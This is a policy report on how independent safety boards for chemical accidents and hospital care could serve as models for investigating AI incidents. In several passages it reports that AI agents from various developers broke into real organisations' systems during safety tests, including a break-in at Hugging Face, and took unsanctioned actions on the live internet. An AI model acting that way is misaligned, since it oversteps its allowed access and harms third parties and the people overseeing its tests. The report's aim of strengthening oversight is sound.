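# Independent investigation of serious AI incidents: lessons from chemical and hospital safety boards

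## What is an independent safety investigation, and why is one wanted for AI?

A safety investigation is an inquiry into an accident or near miss whose only aim is to stop it from happening again. The investigators establish what happened and why, publish their findings and propose changes. They do not settle who was at fault, and they cannot fine anyone or award damages. In some industries, a permanent public body called a safety board does this work. Aviation is the best-known example, but the United States also has a board for chemical accidents, and England has one for harm to patients. Whether artificial intelligence should have one became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents (AI models that act on computer systems by themselves) got into the systems of real organisations during tests.

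### The terms

An incident is an event that causes harm, such as a passenger missing a badly lit step in a railway station, falling and breaking a wrist. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If another passenger had missed the same step a week earlier and caught the handrail, anyone who looked into it could have learned the same thing about the step before the injury. A safety investigator would ask why the lamp was out, which staff knew, and why the repair had waited. The investigator might then recommend that the station's owner check every lamp monthly. A published proposal like this, addressed to a named body, is called a safety recommendation, and the body usually has no legal duty to adopt it. An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm.

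In European aviation law, *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) describes a safety investigation as gathering and analysing information, drawing conclusions about causes and contributing factors and, when appropriate, making recommendations. Under its definition of "causes", naming one "does not imply the assignment of fault", so an investigator can write that a mechanic left out a part and then ask why the part was so easy to leave out. The regulation defines an "accident" as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, and a "serious incident" as a near miss in which an accident was highly probable. Member states must investigate both, with exceptions for some drones and light aircraft.

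The vocabulary is less settled for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if it has led to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm". Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. There is also no agreed way to count incidents, so one model failing in the same way in a thousand places could count as one incident or a thousand.

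### The original model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the model for the American chemical board and the usual point of reference for other safety boards. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation and made it a separate agency in 1974. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022), the department had operating and regulatory duties of its own, and an accident might expose faults in the system it oversaw. NTSB investigators gather evidence from the scene, records and interviews, reconstruct the sequence of events and propose a probable cause, the formal finding of why the accident happened, for the board to adopt. The reports that board members approved between 2016 and 2020 took about 20 months on average. The board also sends safety recommendations to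 whoever can act on them, and has issued more than 15,800 since 1967, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment," it tells recipients in the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each one within 90 days but may refuse it, under the statute in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the board had found that failures at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, led to a mid-air collision that killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025. In September 2026 the board classed the FAA's answers to 11 of its 33 recommendations as unacceptable. It could publish that verdict and lobby Congress, but it could not compel the FAA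 to act.

### Other inquiries into the same event

A serious accident usually sets off several inquiries at once. They ask different questions, and different people hold the evidence.

In its own review, a company tries to find out what went wrong and what it should change. It holds the records, picks the reviewers, sets the scope and decides how much to publish. The review can start within hours, and the reviewers know the system better than any outsider. When Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) appeared in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said they were still conducting their own investigations into how their agents had compromised other organisations' systems during testing.

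A regulator brings an enforcement case to determine whether someone broke a rule and what penalty or order should follow. It uses its powers to inspect premises and demand documents, and concentrates on evidence that would prove the breach. If no rule covered the conduct, the regulator may have no case to bring, however much the conduct contributed to the accident.

Police and prosecutors ask whether someone committed a crime, and they hold their evidence for a trial. The NTSB does not try to answer that question, and its investigations normally take priority over those of any other federal agency (OpenJurist, *49 U.S.C. § 1131*). The FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, notifies the board that the circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act, but the board may continue its own work. Intent is a hard test to apply to AI incidents.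 The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed three of the summer's incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) and stressed that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did. A detective looking for a person who meant to break in might well find no one, and someone would still need to explain why the break-in happened.

A lawsuit determines who owes compensation to whom. Each side holds its own evidence and gets the other's through discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial. A settlement can keep much of that evidence out of public view. In the United States, the statute in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation* bars the use of any part of an NTSB board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Under the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, litigants may still use the investigators' factual reports, so the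 measurements and interviews behind the board's opinion about the cause can be used in court even though the opinion itself cannot.

In a safety investigation, the board controls the evidence. Anyone who knowingly and without authority conceals or withholds a piece of a crashed civil aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. The NTSB lets manufacturers and operators join its inquiries as "parties". According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, this system helps its resources cover about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. Other government agencies may also take part, but they have no say in deciding the probable cause. European law goes further and forbids the investigating authority to take instructions from anyone. A safety investigation does not replace the other four inquiries, and European law requires it to run separately from any proceedings over blame and without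 prejudice to them.

### Why chemicals and hospitals

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates accidental chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. Congress authorised it in 1990, and it began work in 1998. The CSB says that it issues no fines or citations, and that it has sent teams to roughly 180 incidents and made more than 1,000 recommendations.

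The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which opened in October 2023, investigates risks to patients in England's National Health Service (NHS), and in private care where the lessons could help the NHS. Its investigators study how the whole system of care allowed harm to happen, and they do not assign blame or liability.

Chemical and hospital safety boards may be closer models for AI than the NTSB is, because much of aviation's success depends on standardisation. In September 2022 a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that trims the tail, which had allowed a nut to unscrew in flight. The manufacturer then revised its maintenance manual to require a new ring at every repair, and that one change applied to every aircraft of the type.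 Each chemical plant, by contrast, has largely its own equipment, mix of substances and operating habits, and much the same is true of hospital wards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, also build different systems, test them in different ways and replace them within months. A finding about one developer's test network may not apply to any other developer's, so the lesson has to be about how the company manages its tests.

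The CSB already works at that level. It says that root causes are usually deficiencies in safety management systems, meaning the ways a company identifies and controls its hazards. To find them, its investigators have to enter the plant and read its safety records, inventories and operating procedures. An AI incident may leave no trace outside a company's logs, unlike an aircraft crash, where outsiders can often see the wreck. Toner (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that AI companies resemble chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. In such places, the work inside the building is itself the risk, and the authorities oversee that work as well as the product.

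Congress designed the CSB to investigate a chemical release whether or not it violated any law. That approach also suits AI, which has weak common standards and few settled rules.

The parallel has limits. A chemical release mostly hurts people nearby, while an AI agent can do damage on a stranger's server in another country. AI is more like aviation in one respect, because an agent's transcript, the record of what it received, wrote and did during a task, resembles the data on a flight recorder. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not support incident investigation.

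### The case for AI and the first objection

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic had said by early August 2026 that their models had hacked into real organisations during routine safety tests. Meta and Google had similar cases. The public learned of these cases mostly through voluntary disclosure. The best-known one, in which OpenAI models broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, is public only because the two companies chose to disclose it, Toner writes, and no policy on frontier AI then in force would have required anyone to tell even a government. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) quotes a paper in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. They occurred over four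 days in July, in 122 attempts at two of the institute's own hacking exercises. The attempts on real people and organisations failed and, as far as the institute knew, harmed nobody. That makes the episode a near miss, which would have fallen outside the remit of a board that followed the OECD's definition.

Google, by contrast, knew in July of three intrusions during tests in May but confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* got in touch, Willison notes. The company said it had not thought they warranted public disclosure. An outside contractor, Irregular, ran the tests and was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The incidents at the four companies may be connected, though Irregular's involvement does not show that it was at fault. An internal review at any one company would cover only that company's part. An investigator with access to all four could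 compare the incidents.

A sceptic can answer that the existing arrangements worked. The AI Security Institute published its account within about a week and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, while OpenAI said it was preparing guidance with Irregular on containing models during tests. By comparison, 20 months for an NTSB report looks slow, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. The sceptic can add that if companies need watching, regulators can do it. Even in England, support for separate investigators seems mixed. Under a plan described in HSSIB's annual report for 2024–25, HSSIB is to become a "discrete entity" within the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects health and care providers.

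Congress took the opposite view when it created the CSB. In the legislative history quoted in the CSB's *Agency Roles and Responsibilities*, it complained that agencies which also enforce rules concentrate on violations and on the immediate cause, "almost to the exclusion of other contributing factors". The Washington collision raises a further difficulty, because the regulator was part of the cause. But this evidence amounts to one legislature's opinion and one accident, and neither concerns AI. Answering the sceptic requires a record of whether outsiders who investigated chemical releases, hospital deaths or AI incidents found causes that the company and its regulator had missed, and whether anyone then fixed them.

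## How does the US Chemical Safety Board investigate an accident?

CSB investigators can enter a damaged plant, question its staff under oath and read the company's files, but they cannot order anyone to make repairs. Their powers come from one subsection of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which is reproduced in the CSB's *Legislative Authority*. Companies have gone to court more than once over the subsection's wording, so the details matter to anyone drafting a similar law for AI.

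### What the statute covers

The president appoints five board members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from people with a record in fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering and toxicology. The board must establish and publish the cause or probable cause of every chemical release within its remit. Taken literally, this mandate would require a few dozen people to investigate every fatal chemical leak in the country. *Proposed Management Challenges and Internal Control Weakness* (Elkins, 2014) puts the need to clarify the mandate first on a list of the board's problems. Elkins was inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), an office that also audits the board.

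The Chemical Safety Board must investigate a release that kills or seriously injures members of the public, or that could have caused substantial property damage or a number of deaths or injuries among them. This duty covers some near misses, but only if something escaped. The board may also study a hazard when nothing has escaped. For its first such study, in 2002, it reviewed more than 150 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions. It then recommended regulatory changes to the EPA and to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. A board for AI could use the same power to compare many small failures that would not individually justify an investigation.

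Investigators may enter any property where a qualifying release has happened after showing their credentials and a written notice. They may take samples there and inspect records, equipment and process controls. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and it can order companies that handle extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions. Employees and their representatives have a right to take part in inspections.

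The board gives trade secrets limited protection. A company can ask it to keep a record confidential by showing that publication would probably do substantial harm to the company's competitive position. Data about the chemical release do not qualify. The board may still share a confidential record with federal officials who work under the same act, and it may not withhold the record from Congress. AI developers would surely raise the same concern about their models and training methods. The board's approach is a workable answer because investigators see everything, and companies can dispute only what the investigators publish.

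The board cannot fine anyone or impose safety rules on industry. It can propose a rule to the EPA or the Secretary of Labor, who must answer within 180 days and explain any refusal. The board can issue its own binding regulations only on accident reporting.

### How the board hears of an accident

In 1990, Congress ordered the CSB to write a regulation requiring companies to report accidental chemical releases. The board did so only in 2020, after a federal court ordered it to in 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Chemical Safety Board Quietly Expands Its Incidents Review*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024), the owner or operator of a plant has eight hours to report a release that has killed someone, put someone in hospital as an inpatient or done at least $1 million of damage. The board had proposed four hours but doubled the limit after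 critical comments, according to AIHA's *CSB Approves Final Rule on Accidental Chemical Release Reporting* (2020). A company that has already reported to the National Response Center, the federal contact point for chemical and oil spills, can instead send the CSB the reference number within 30 minutes of that report.

The company's report names the substance, briefly describes what happened and gives the numbers of dead and injured if the company knows them. According to the board's guidance, summarised in AIHA's *CSB Publishes Guidance on Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2022), this takes no more than ten minutes. The company can correct its report without penalty for 30 days, so it has one less reason to wait until the facts are certain. If a company fails to report, the CSB passes the case to the EPA, which can seek penalties or go to court.

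Plants must report accidents to the Chemical Safety Board within eight hours so that the board can decide whether to send anyone. Plants also report accidents to the EPA under a separate programme, but those reports can arrive six months later. The board's *ARR Supporting Statement A* (2024) explains that it must make its decision long before then.

### From the first call to the final report

Under the Chemical Safety Board's *Board Order 028* (2026), the chair consults the other members and then decides whether to open an investigation and deploy a team. The members can vote to recall the team. Most reports do not lead to a deployment. According to the board's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), companies reported 120 incidents in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and the board sent staff to six. The board now also publishes short summaries of accidents it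 has not visited, and it covered 81 of them in three volumes that year. Staff review some other reported incidents remotely.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Board Order 040* (2017) sets out who does what in an investigation. Before the team leaves for the site, the board's lawyers issue the written notice that gives it the right to enter. They also help draft agreements with the company about who controls the site and how to preserve the evidence. One lead investigator, called the investigator-in-charge, normally stays with the case from the first meeting with the company to the final report. At a site with a union or a safety committee, the lead investigator must also involve employees and their representatives, for instance when the team walks through the plant or plans equipment tests.

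Interviews are voluntary at first. If a witness refuses, the board can subpoena the witness and take a deposition, which is testimony under oath. The witness may bring a lawyer, but under federal rules the lawyer may object during questioning only that a question falls outside the investigation or that the witness has a legal privilege not to answer. Investigators also request documents first, then use a subpoena if the company does not comply. Meanwhile, they photograph the scene, collect chemical samples and broken equipment, and send what needs testing to independent laboratories.

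The team then compares what the company did with the relevant laws and industry standards. It also asks whether those laws and standards were good enough, which a regulator bringing an enforcement case has little reason to ask. The team must also produce a formal analysis of causes. It may use a logic tree, which works backwards from the accident through the events and conditions that produced it, or an AcciMap, which charts contributing decisions at every level from the equipment up to management and government.

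A separate office in the agency helps write the recommendations. The draft goes to reviewers inside and outside the agency, and the lawyers prepare non-disclosure agreements for the outside review. If the staff disagree on a substantive point, the executive director must attach a summary of the opposing views and explain the proposed resolution. The board members approve or reject the report by a written vote or at a public meeting.

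The CSB publishes factual updates before its final report. In May 2026 a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid, killing 11 people. According to *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026), a CSB update three months later disclosed that an inspection contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before the failure, and that the company had not made the recommended repairs. The board had not yet determined the cause, but any mill with a similar tank could act on the update at once. Early updates like this partly answer the complaint that a safety board is too slow for AI.

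The board also turns some investigations into videos, which explain the accident to people who won't read the report. Its 101 videos had drawn more than 70 million views by September 2025.

In fiscal 2025, the CSB had 42 staff and $14.4 million. Three of its five board seats were filled for most of the year, and two at the end. It finished four investigations, which took between 365 and 465 days from first deployment to final report. Its investigation of the June 2025 explosion at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, took slightly longer. The board released its findings in September 2026, as WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026) reported. The explosion hurt few people but did $95 million of damage. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports that the immediate cause was that valves were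 opened inadvertently and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace.

### Texas City

In its best-known investigation, the CSB looked far beyond the immediate cause of the accident. On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol. For about three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tall distillation tower without draining any from it. The level gauge gave a false reading, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overfilled, and liquid poured out of a vent stack that opened into the air. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were all contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

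The operators had departed from the written start-up procedure, and the board also investigated why this seemed normal to them. In its final report, published in March 2007, the board found that earlier start-ups had often departed from the procedure too. Some of the operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and one person at the control board was running three units at once.

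The board then examined the management decisions behind these conditions. BP's executives had set a target of cutting fixed costs by 25% after the company merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, and they asked for another large cut for 2005 although much of the plant was in poor repair. They were also reassured by the site's low rate of personal injuries, which mostly counts falls, cuts and strains. That rate can improve for years while the risk of an explosion grows, because explosions are rare and a worn gauge injures nobody until it contributes to an accident. The board also looked at the regulator, OSHA, which had cited the refinery in 1992 over a similar vent stack, then withdrawn the citation in a settlement.

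BP's own investigators had already reported a poor safety culture at the refinery in December 2005, so outsiders don't deserve all the credit. The CSB mainly added findings about senior executives' decisions and OSHA's failure to press its own complaint. Employees are badly placed to investigate their own executives, and a regulator is unlikely to volunteer its own failures.

Five months after the explosion, the CSB urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety at all its US refineries. BP did, and the panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, reported in January 2007. In its final report, the CSB asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in refinery safety to its main board. It asked the American Petroleum Institute (the industry's trade association) and the United Steelworkers union to write standards for measuring the risk of major accidents and for limiting fatigue.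 It also asked OSHA to inspect refineries more thoroughly and to make companies assess how mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts would affect safety before carrying them out.

The point about injury rates seems to me the most useful one for AI, if one may put it that way of a refinery.

A developer could count the harmful answers its chatbot gives, but a drop in that number would not show whether its test networks are properly isolated.

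### Challenges to the board's powers

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission, the Coast Guard, BP and others soon began investigating. The Chemical Safety Board chose to focus on organisational factors and regulation, which it knew well, and to leave out most of what the others had covered.

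Transocean, the rig's owner, refused to comply with the board's subpoenas. The CSB investigates releases from a "stationary source", and Transocean argued that a floating rig was not one. It also cited a clause that bars the board from investigating marine oil spills. A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the board in 2014, more than four years after the explosion. The panel treated the rig as stationary while it was connected to the well.

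The dispute arose because the board's jurisdiction was defined by the kind of place where an accident happens. Congress presumably had factories in mind, and a rig that could move fit the definition poorly. An AI law that gave investigators access to a developer's "facilities", or to models above a set size, would invite the same dispute the first time an agent caused harm from rented servers or a smaller model was at fault. A safer draft would base jurisdiction on the harm or near miss and let investigators get evidence from whoever holds it.

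A second case concerned whether the board can demand records about a chemical that was not released. In 2015 an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw debris close to a tank containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The tank stayed intact, and ExxonMobil resisted subpoenas for records about the acid. The Ninth Circuit sided with the board. EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB’s Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases* describes the ruling as confirming the board's authority to demand information about potential future risks. An AI statute could settle this question in advance by naming near misses as grounds for a subpoena.

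In West, Texas, the CSB's dispute was with other investigators. On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company detonated ammonium nitrate stored there, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and the state fire marshal treated the site as a possible crime scene. Rafael Moure-Eraso, then the CSB's chair, complained to the Senate that they had kept the board's investigators away for weeks and irreversibly altered the site.

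The ATF also investigated whether someone had started the fire deliberately, and in 2016 it announced that someone had. The CSB's questions did not depend on the answer, because arson would not explain why so many people lived and worked beside a store that could explode. The CSB's report, published earlier that year, covered the wooden bins that held the fertiliser, the lack of sprinklers, gaps in regulation, and the homes and schools nearby.

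The CSB's statute requires it to "coordinate" with other agencies but, unlike the NTSB's, does not give it priority over other federal investigators. An agreement about controlling a site binds only those who sign it. For an AI board, the law would need to specify who secures the evidence first and how soon the others get it. Digital records are easier to share than a physical accident site because police and safety investigators can each have an identical copy, provided that someone has preserved the original.

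### Late reports

The CSB was slow to complete investigations despite its legal powers. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Needs to Complete More Timely Investigations* (July 2013) found that the board had planned to complete 53 investigations from fiscal 2007 to 2012 but completed 31. It finished all six planned for 2008 and two of the eight planned for 2012. Six cases had been open for more than three years. One concerned a worker killed at the Texas City refinery in January 2008 when the top of a steel filter housing blew off, ten months after the CSB's report on the earlier explosion there.

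The auditors found that the board had never defined a "timely" investigation and had no plan for closing its old ones. It was also losing an average of 15% of its investigators a year. Managers blamed a lack of resources and the need to keep moving people to new accidents. They had put the Texas City case and another fatal one on hold to work on Deepwater Horizon. The board accepted six of the auditors' nine recommendations.

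Members of Congress had also been complaining. Senator Patty Murray objected that after more than three years the board had still not finished investigating a fatal accident at the Tesoro refinery in her state, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Chemical board’s unfinished investigations hinder agency mission, IG finds*. The board was also taking on little new work, investigating only one of 27 fatal chemical accidents in fiscal 2015, according to inspector general figures reported in *Watchdog Plagued By 'Investigative Gap,' Low Morale* (Bermel, 2016).

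The problem continued after that leadership left. After a hearing in September 2021, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce pressed the chair, in its *Additional Questions for the Record* (2021), about a refinery accident in Philadelphia in June 2019. The CSB had described its report on that accident as complete ten months before the hearing. When the inspector general criticised the board again in 2022, its two members agreed that there was "much work to be done to get this agency back on track", according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. They said they were hiring investigators and had streamlined the review of reports.

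The CSB cleared its backlog of 17 investigations, some of which dated from 2016, by December 2023. It had fewer than five board members at the time, and its budget had risen only from $13.4 million to $14.4 million, which suggests that management had caused much of the delay. The CSB now says its investigations take about a year, but that figure covers only closed cases. Its investigation of the July 2023 explosions at a Dow plant in Louisiana was still open at the end of September 2025, when the board reported having no backlog.

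The CSB says limited resources keep it from visiting more of the accidents reported to it. Its *Budget Request FY 2027* records a White House proposal to give it no funding.

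## How do national hospital safety investigators work?

Serious harm to patients is far more common than fatal chemical accidents, which are rare enough for the CSB to study a few of them in depth. Before England had a national investigator with legal powers, the NHS carried out about 20,000 local investigations of serious patient safety incidents a year, according to the UK government's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment*. A national body of about 50 people could not repeat that work. England's investigator therefore usually uses one or a few cases to study a danger that exists in many hospitals.

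### Why England wanted a national investigator

Hospitals investigated themselves, and the government judged the quality of their investigations inconsistent. Managers had reasons to keep an inquiry narrow, since the staff involved were their colleagues and the family might sue. In 2016 the CQC reviewed how NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, investigated deaths, and reported that relatives often had a poor experience and were not always treated with honesty or respect. The problem seems to have lasted. The law requires hospitals to tell families the truth, but Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary who set up the first national investigator, told MPs in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that hospital lawyers still advise saying nothing after a fatal mistake, in case it harms the hospital in court.

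Hunt took the idea from air and rail accident investigation. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) began work in April 2017 under Keith Conradi, who had run the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. HSIB was part of the NHS's own administration and could not compel anyone to give evidence. In 2018 it also took over the investigation of certain cases of serious harm in childbirth, according to MDU Journal's *Working with healthcare safety investigations*.

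Parliament replaced HSIB with HSSIB through the Health and Care Act 2022. The new body opened in October 2023 with legal powers and a separate legal identity. In October 2026 the government dropped its plan to move HSSIB into the CQC and revised its proposals so that HSSIB would keep its current status (Department of Health and Social Care, *Health Bill*, 2026).

### Powers, money and staff

Part 4 of the 2022 Act, *The Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, lets HSSIB investigate any incident that occurs in England during health care and has, or may have, implications for patient safety. The words "may have" cover near misses. The definition does not depend on the type of building or equipment involved, so HSSIB is unlikely to face a dispute like the CSB's with Transocean. A law for AI incidents could copy this wording almost unchanged.

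HSSIB's investigators first ask for what they need. If that fails, they can enter and search premises, seize items and compel people to speak to them, according to HSSIB's *How we investigate*. Anyone who obstructs them commits an offence. Investigators read medical records, local policies and earlier incident reports, and they watch staff at work, because practice on a ward may differ from the written procedure. The law protects most of what people tell them from disclosure.

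The health department gave HSSIB £5.826 million for 2024–25, and about £4.8 million of HSSIB's spending went on staff, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). HSSIB employed the equivalent of fewer than 50 full-time people, all working remotely. Its investigators' professional backgrounds include health care, engineering, psychology and law, and some came from aviation, rail and defence. The CSB had slightly fewer staff and roughly twice the money. An AI board might also manage with a small staff, but it would probably need more money than HSSIB, because experts on frontier models and the computing needed to test those models are both expensive.

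### How HSSIB chooses a subject

HSSIB hears of problems from hospitals, patients, members of the public and the CQC, but has no equivalent of the CSB's eight-hour reporting rule. It decides which problems to investigate, though the health secretary can also order an investigation and set a date for the final report.

HSSIB rates each possible subject as minor, moderate or major against four criteria. The first two are how badly the problem has harmed or could harm patients or staff, and how widely it occurs, from a single hospital to the whole country. The other two are whether the problem is linked to health inequalities, and whether an investigation would probably produce new lessons and help to improve safety. A fatal mistake with a machine that only one hospital owns would rate as major for harm but minor for scale.

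These criteria direct HSSIB towards ordinary, widespread risks. The reports listed in its *News, events and blog* for 2026 deal with insulin, digital prescribing, lithium treatment and a function in the electronic referral system that could drop patients from hospital worklists without warning. None is about a disaster at a named place. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) announced that it has also begun to investigate an AI product, ambient voice technology, which drafts notes from conversations between staff and patients. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, said the reason was that the technology is spreading faster than anyone's understanding of its safety.

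Under the Act, HSSIB must publish its criteria and its target times for finishing investigations. When it opens a case, it must describe the incident and the issues it expects to examine. If it abandons a case, it must publicly explain why. An AI board would benefit from the same duty to explain abandoned cases, since companies and politicians would both have an interest in seeing some investigations dropped quietly.

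### From one hip operation to three recommendations

HSSIB calls the case that opens an investigation the "reference event". One reference event involved Teri, a dialysis patient who needed another procedure after receiving the wrong type of vascular graft. The investigators used the case to examine how hospitals select and insert such grafts.

HSIB's first completed investigation followed the same plan. It concerned a 62-year-old man's hip replacement. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Implantation of wrong prostheses during joint replacement surgery*, the surgical team used incompatible parts from different manufacturers. The error came to light several days later, when staff entered the details of the operation in the National Joint Registry. The NHS classes implanting the wrong prosthesis as a "never event", a serious incident that hospitals should always be able to prevent. The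 hospital told HSIB, which chose the operation as the reference event for a national investigation, as the law firm Capsticks explains in *HSIB's first report* (2018).

HSIB examined how theatre staff checked the boxes and what could make the check more reliable. In its June 2018 report, it found, among other things, that barcode scanning could strengthen the check. A hospital investigating alone might instead have told its staff to check more carefully.

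HSIB then made three recommendations, each to a different national body, for changes that a hospital could not have made by itself. It asked NHS Improvement, which oversaw NHS trusts at the time, to add better checking practices to the national standard for verifying implants. It asked the British Standards Institution to revise its standards for implant labels so that staff could read the labels more easily in an operating theatre, and suggested an American guide as a reference. Finally, it asked the National Joint Registry to change how it responds to the data hospitals enter.

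NHS Improvement replied on 11 July, within weeks of the report. In its response, published by HSIB, it said that revised surgical standards would appear by summer 2019, so that it could also take account of a wider CQC review of never events. Every hospital therefore faced another year under the old standard unless it chose to act sooner. Quick factual updates like the CSB's would have been useful, because hospitals could have changed how they checked labels before the new standard appeared.

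HSSIB has since tried to shorten such delays. It publishes some interim reports, and by 2025 it was developing a "rapid response" procedure for urgent risks. It still addresses recommendations only to national organisations. It asks them to reply within 90 days, and publishes the reply or states publicly that none has come. It offers individual hospitals optional questions and prompts.

### What patients, families and staff contribute

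HSSIB must publish a process for involving patients and their families as far as is reasonable and practicable, and patients must be able to find and understand it easily. For example, in the investigations of mental health wards that the health secretary ordered in 2023, HSSIB's teams visited more than 40 care areas run by 30 providers and spoke to over 100 patients, relatives and carers, as well as staff. They published four reports between October 2024 and January 2025, with 17 recommendations in all.

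Patients and relatives often told the investigators that staff had made decisions about care without listening to them. Medical records would probably not have revealed this, because the staff who make the decisions also write the records. The investigators were trained to interview people without making earlier trauma worse. One patient later said the final report described trans people's experiences accurately because the investigators had taken the patient's comments seriously. A senior mental health specialist who advised the investigators said the team had shared drafts several times. HSSIB chose both comments for its annual report, so they are weak evidence of how participants in general felt.

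Staff and patients can both have reasons to keep quiet. Benneyworth told the Health and Social Care Committee that people often tell HSSIB things they would not tell a regulator. Some patients also fear worse treatment if the hospital learns they have complained. In an AI investigation, the equivalent witnesses would be the developer's staff, its contractors and the owners of the systems an agent had damaged. The owners would have little reason to keep quiet, but an engineer who had warned about a badly isolated test network might have a lot to lose by speaking.

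A serious drawback of HSSIB's approach is that a bereaved family may have to go elsewhere for an explanation of a particular death. HSSIB's *Being involved in an investigation* says that its investigations do not replace complaints or other inquiries. England has kept a separate programme for individual maternity cases, which HSSIB's *Equality Impact Assessment* contrasts with HSSIB's wider investigations. HSSIB also published two investigations of single mental health cases in 2026, but mainly to show local investigators how to do such investigations.

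Studying national problems also makes it easier to write reports that are too general to act on. Hunt, who wanted the body to succeed, told MPs that some of its early reports were "a bit woolly". A CSB report has to explain why a particular tower overflowed, and engineers can check the explanation against the gauge and the alarm. There is no comparable way to check a finding that services across a country communicate badly. The hip investigation avoided this problem by making recommendations about specific things, such as a label.

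HSSIB covers many safety issues for a small body. In 2025–26 it published 16 reports with 20 recommendations and launched 16 new investigations (HSSIB, 2026). The number of recommendations over a longer period is less clear. Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB had made 37 from its launch to March 2026, but the mental health reports and the 2025–26 reports already account for 37, and a September 2024 report on ambulance calls from prisons made at least one more. The 2024–25 annual report gives a total of 310, which presumably includes HSIB's recommendations.

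A reference event would suit AI problems that several developers share. A board could have used one of the 2026 test intrusions to start an investigation of how the whole industry isolates its test networks. But if an AI system killed people, the public would expect a full account of that event, and other developers would need the technical details to know whether their own systems could fail the same way.

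### Norway and the United States

Norway's parliament passed a law in 2017 to create a similar body, Ukom, which began work in 2019. Like HSSIB, Ukom chose its own cases and had no role in deciding liability. Its remit also covered care services such as nursing homes. It differed most from HSSIB in how it learned of harm. From 2019, providers had to notify both Ukom and the health regulator immediately when a patient unexpectedly died or suffered very serious harm, and patients and relatives could also notify both bodies.

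Compulsory notification alerted Ukom to serious events across the country, whereas HSSIB depends more on what others choose to bring to it. But the first report also went to an authority that could act against the hospital or its staff, so a manager might write it with legal consequences in mind. An AI law could use one notification for both investigation and enforcement, as Norway did, but investigators would then have to treat the company's first account with caution.

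The United States has no national safety board for hospitals. The Joint Commission, a private non-profit organisation, accredits most of them, and its accreditation helps a hospital qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Under the Commission's policy on "sentinel events", a hospital whose care led to a patient's death or severe harm must analyse the event and prepare a plan to prevent a repetition. It has 45 business days from learning of the event to do both. Most hospitals use root cause analysis. The Commission encourages hospitals to report these events to it but does not require them to. Many states have their own reporting rules.

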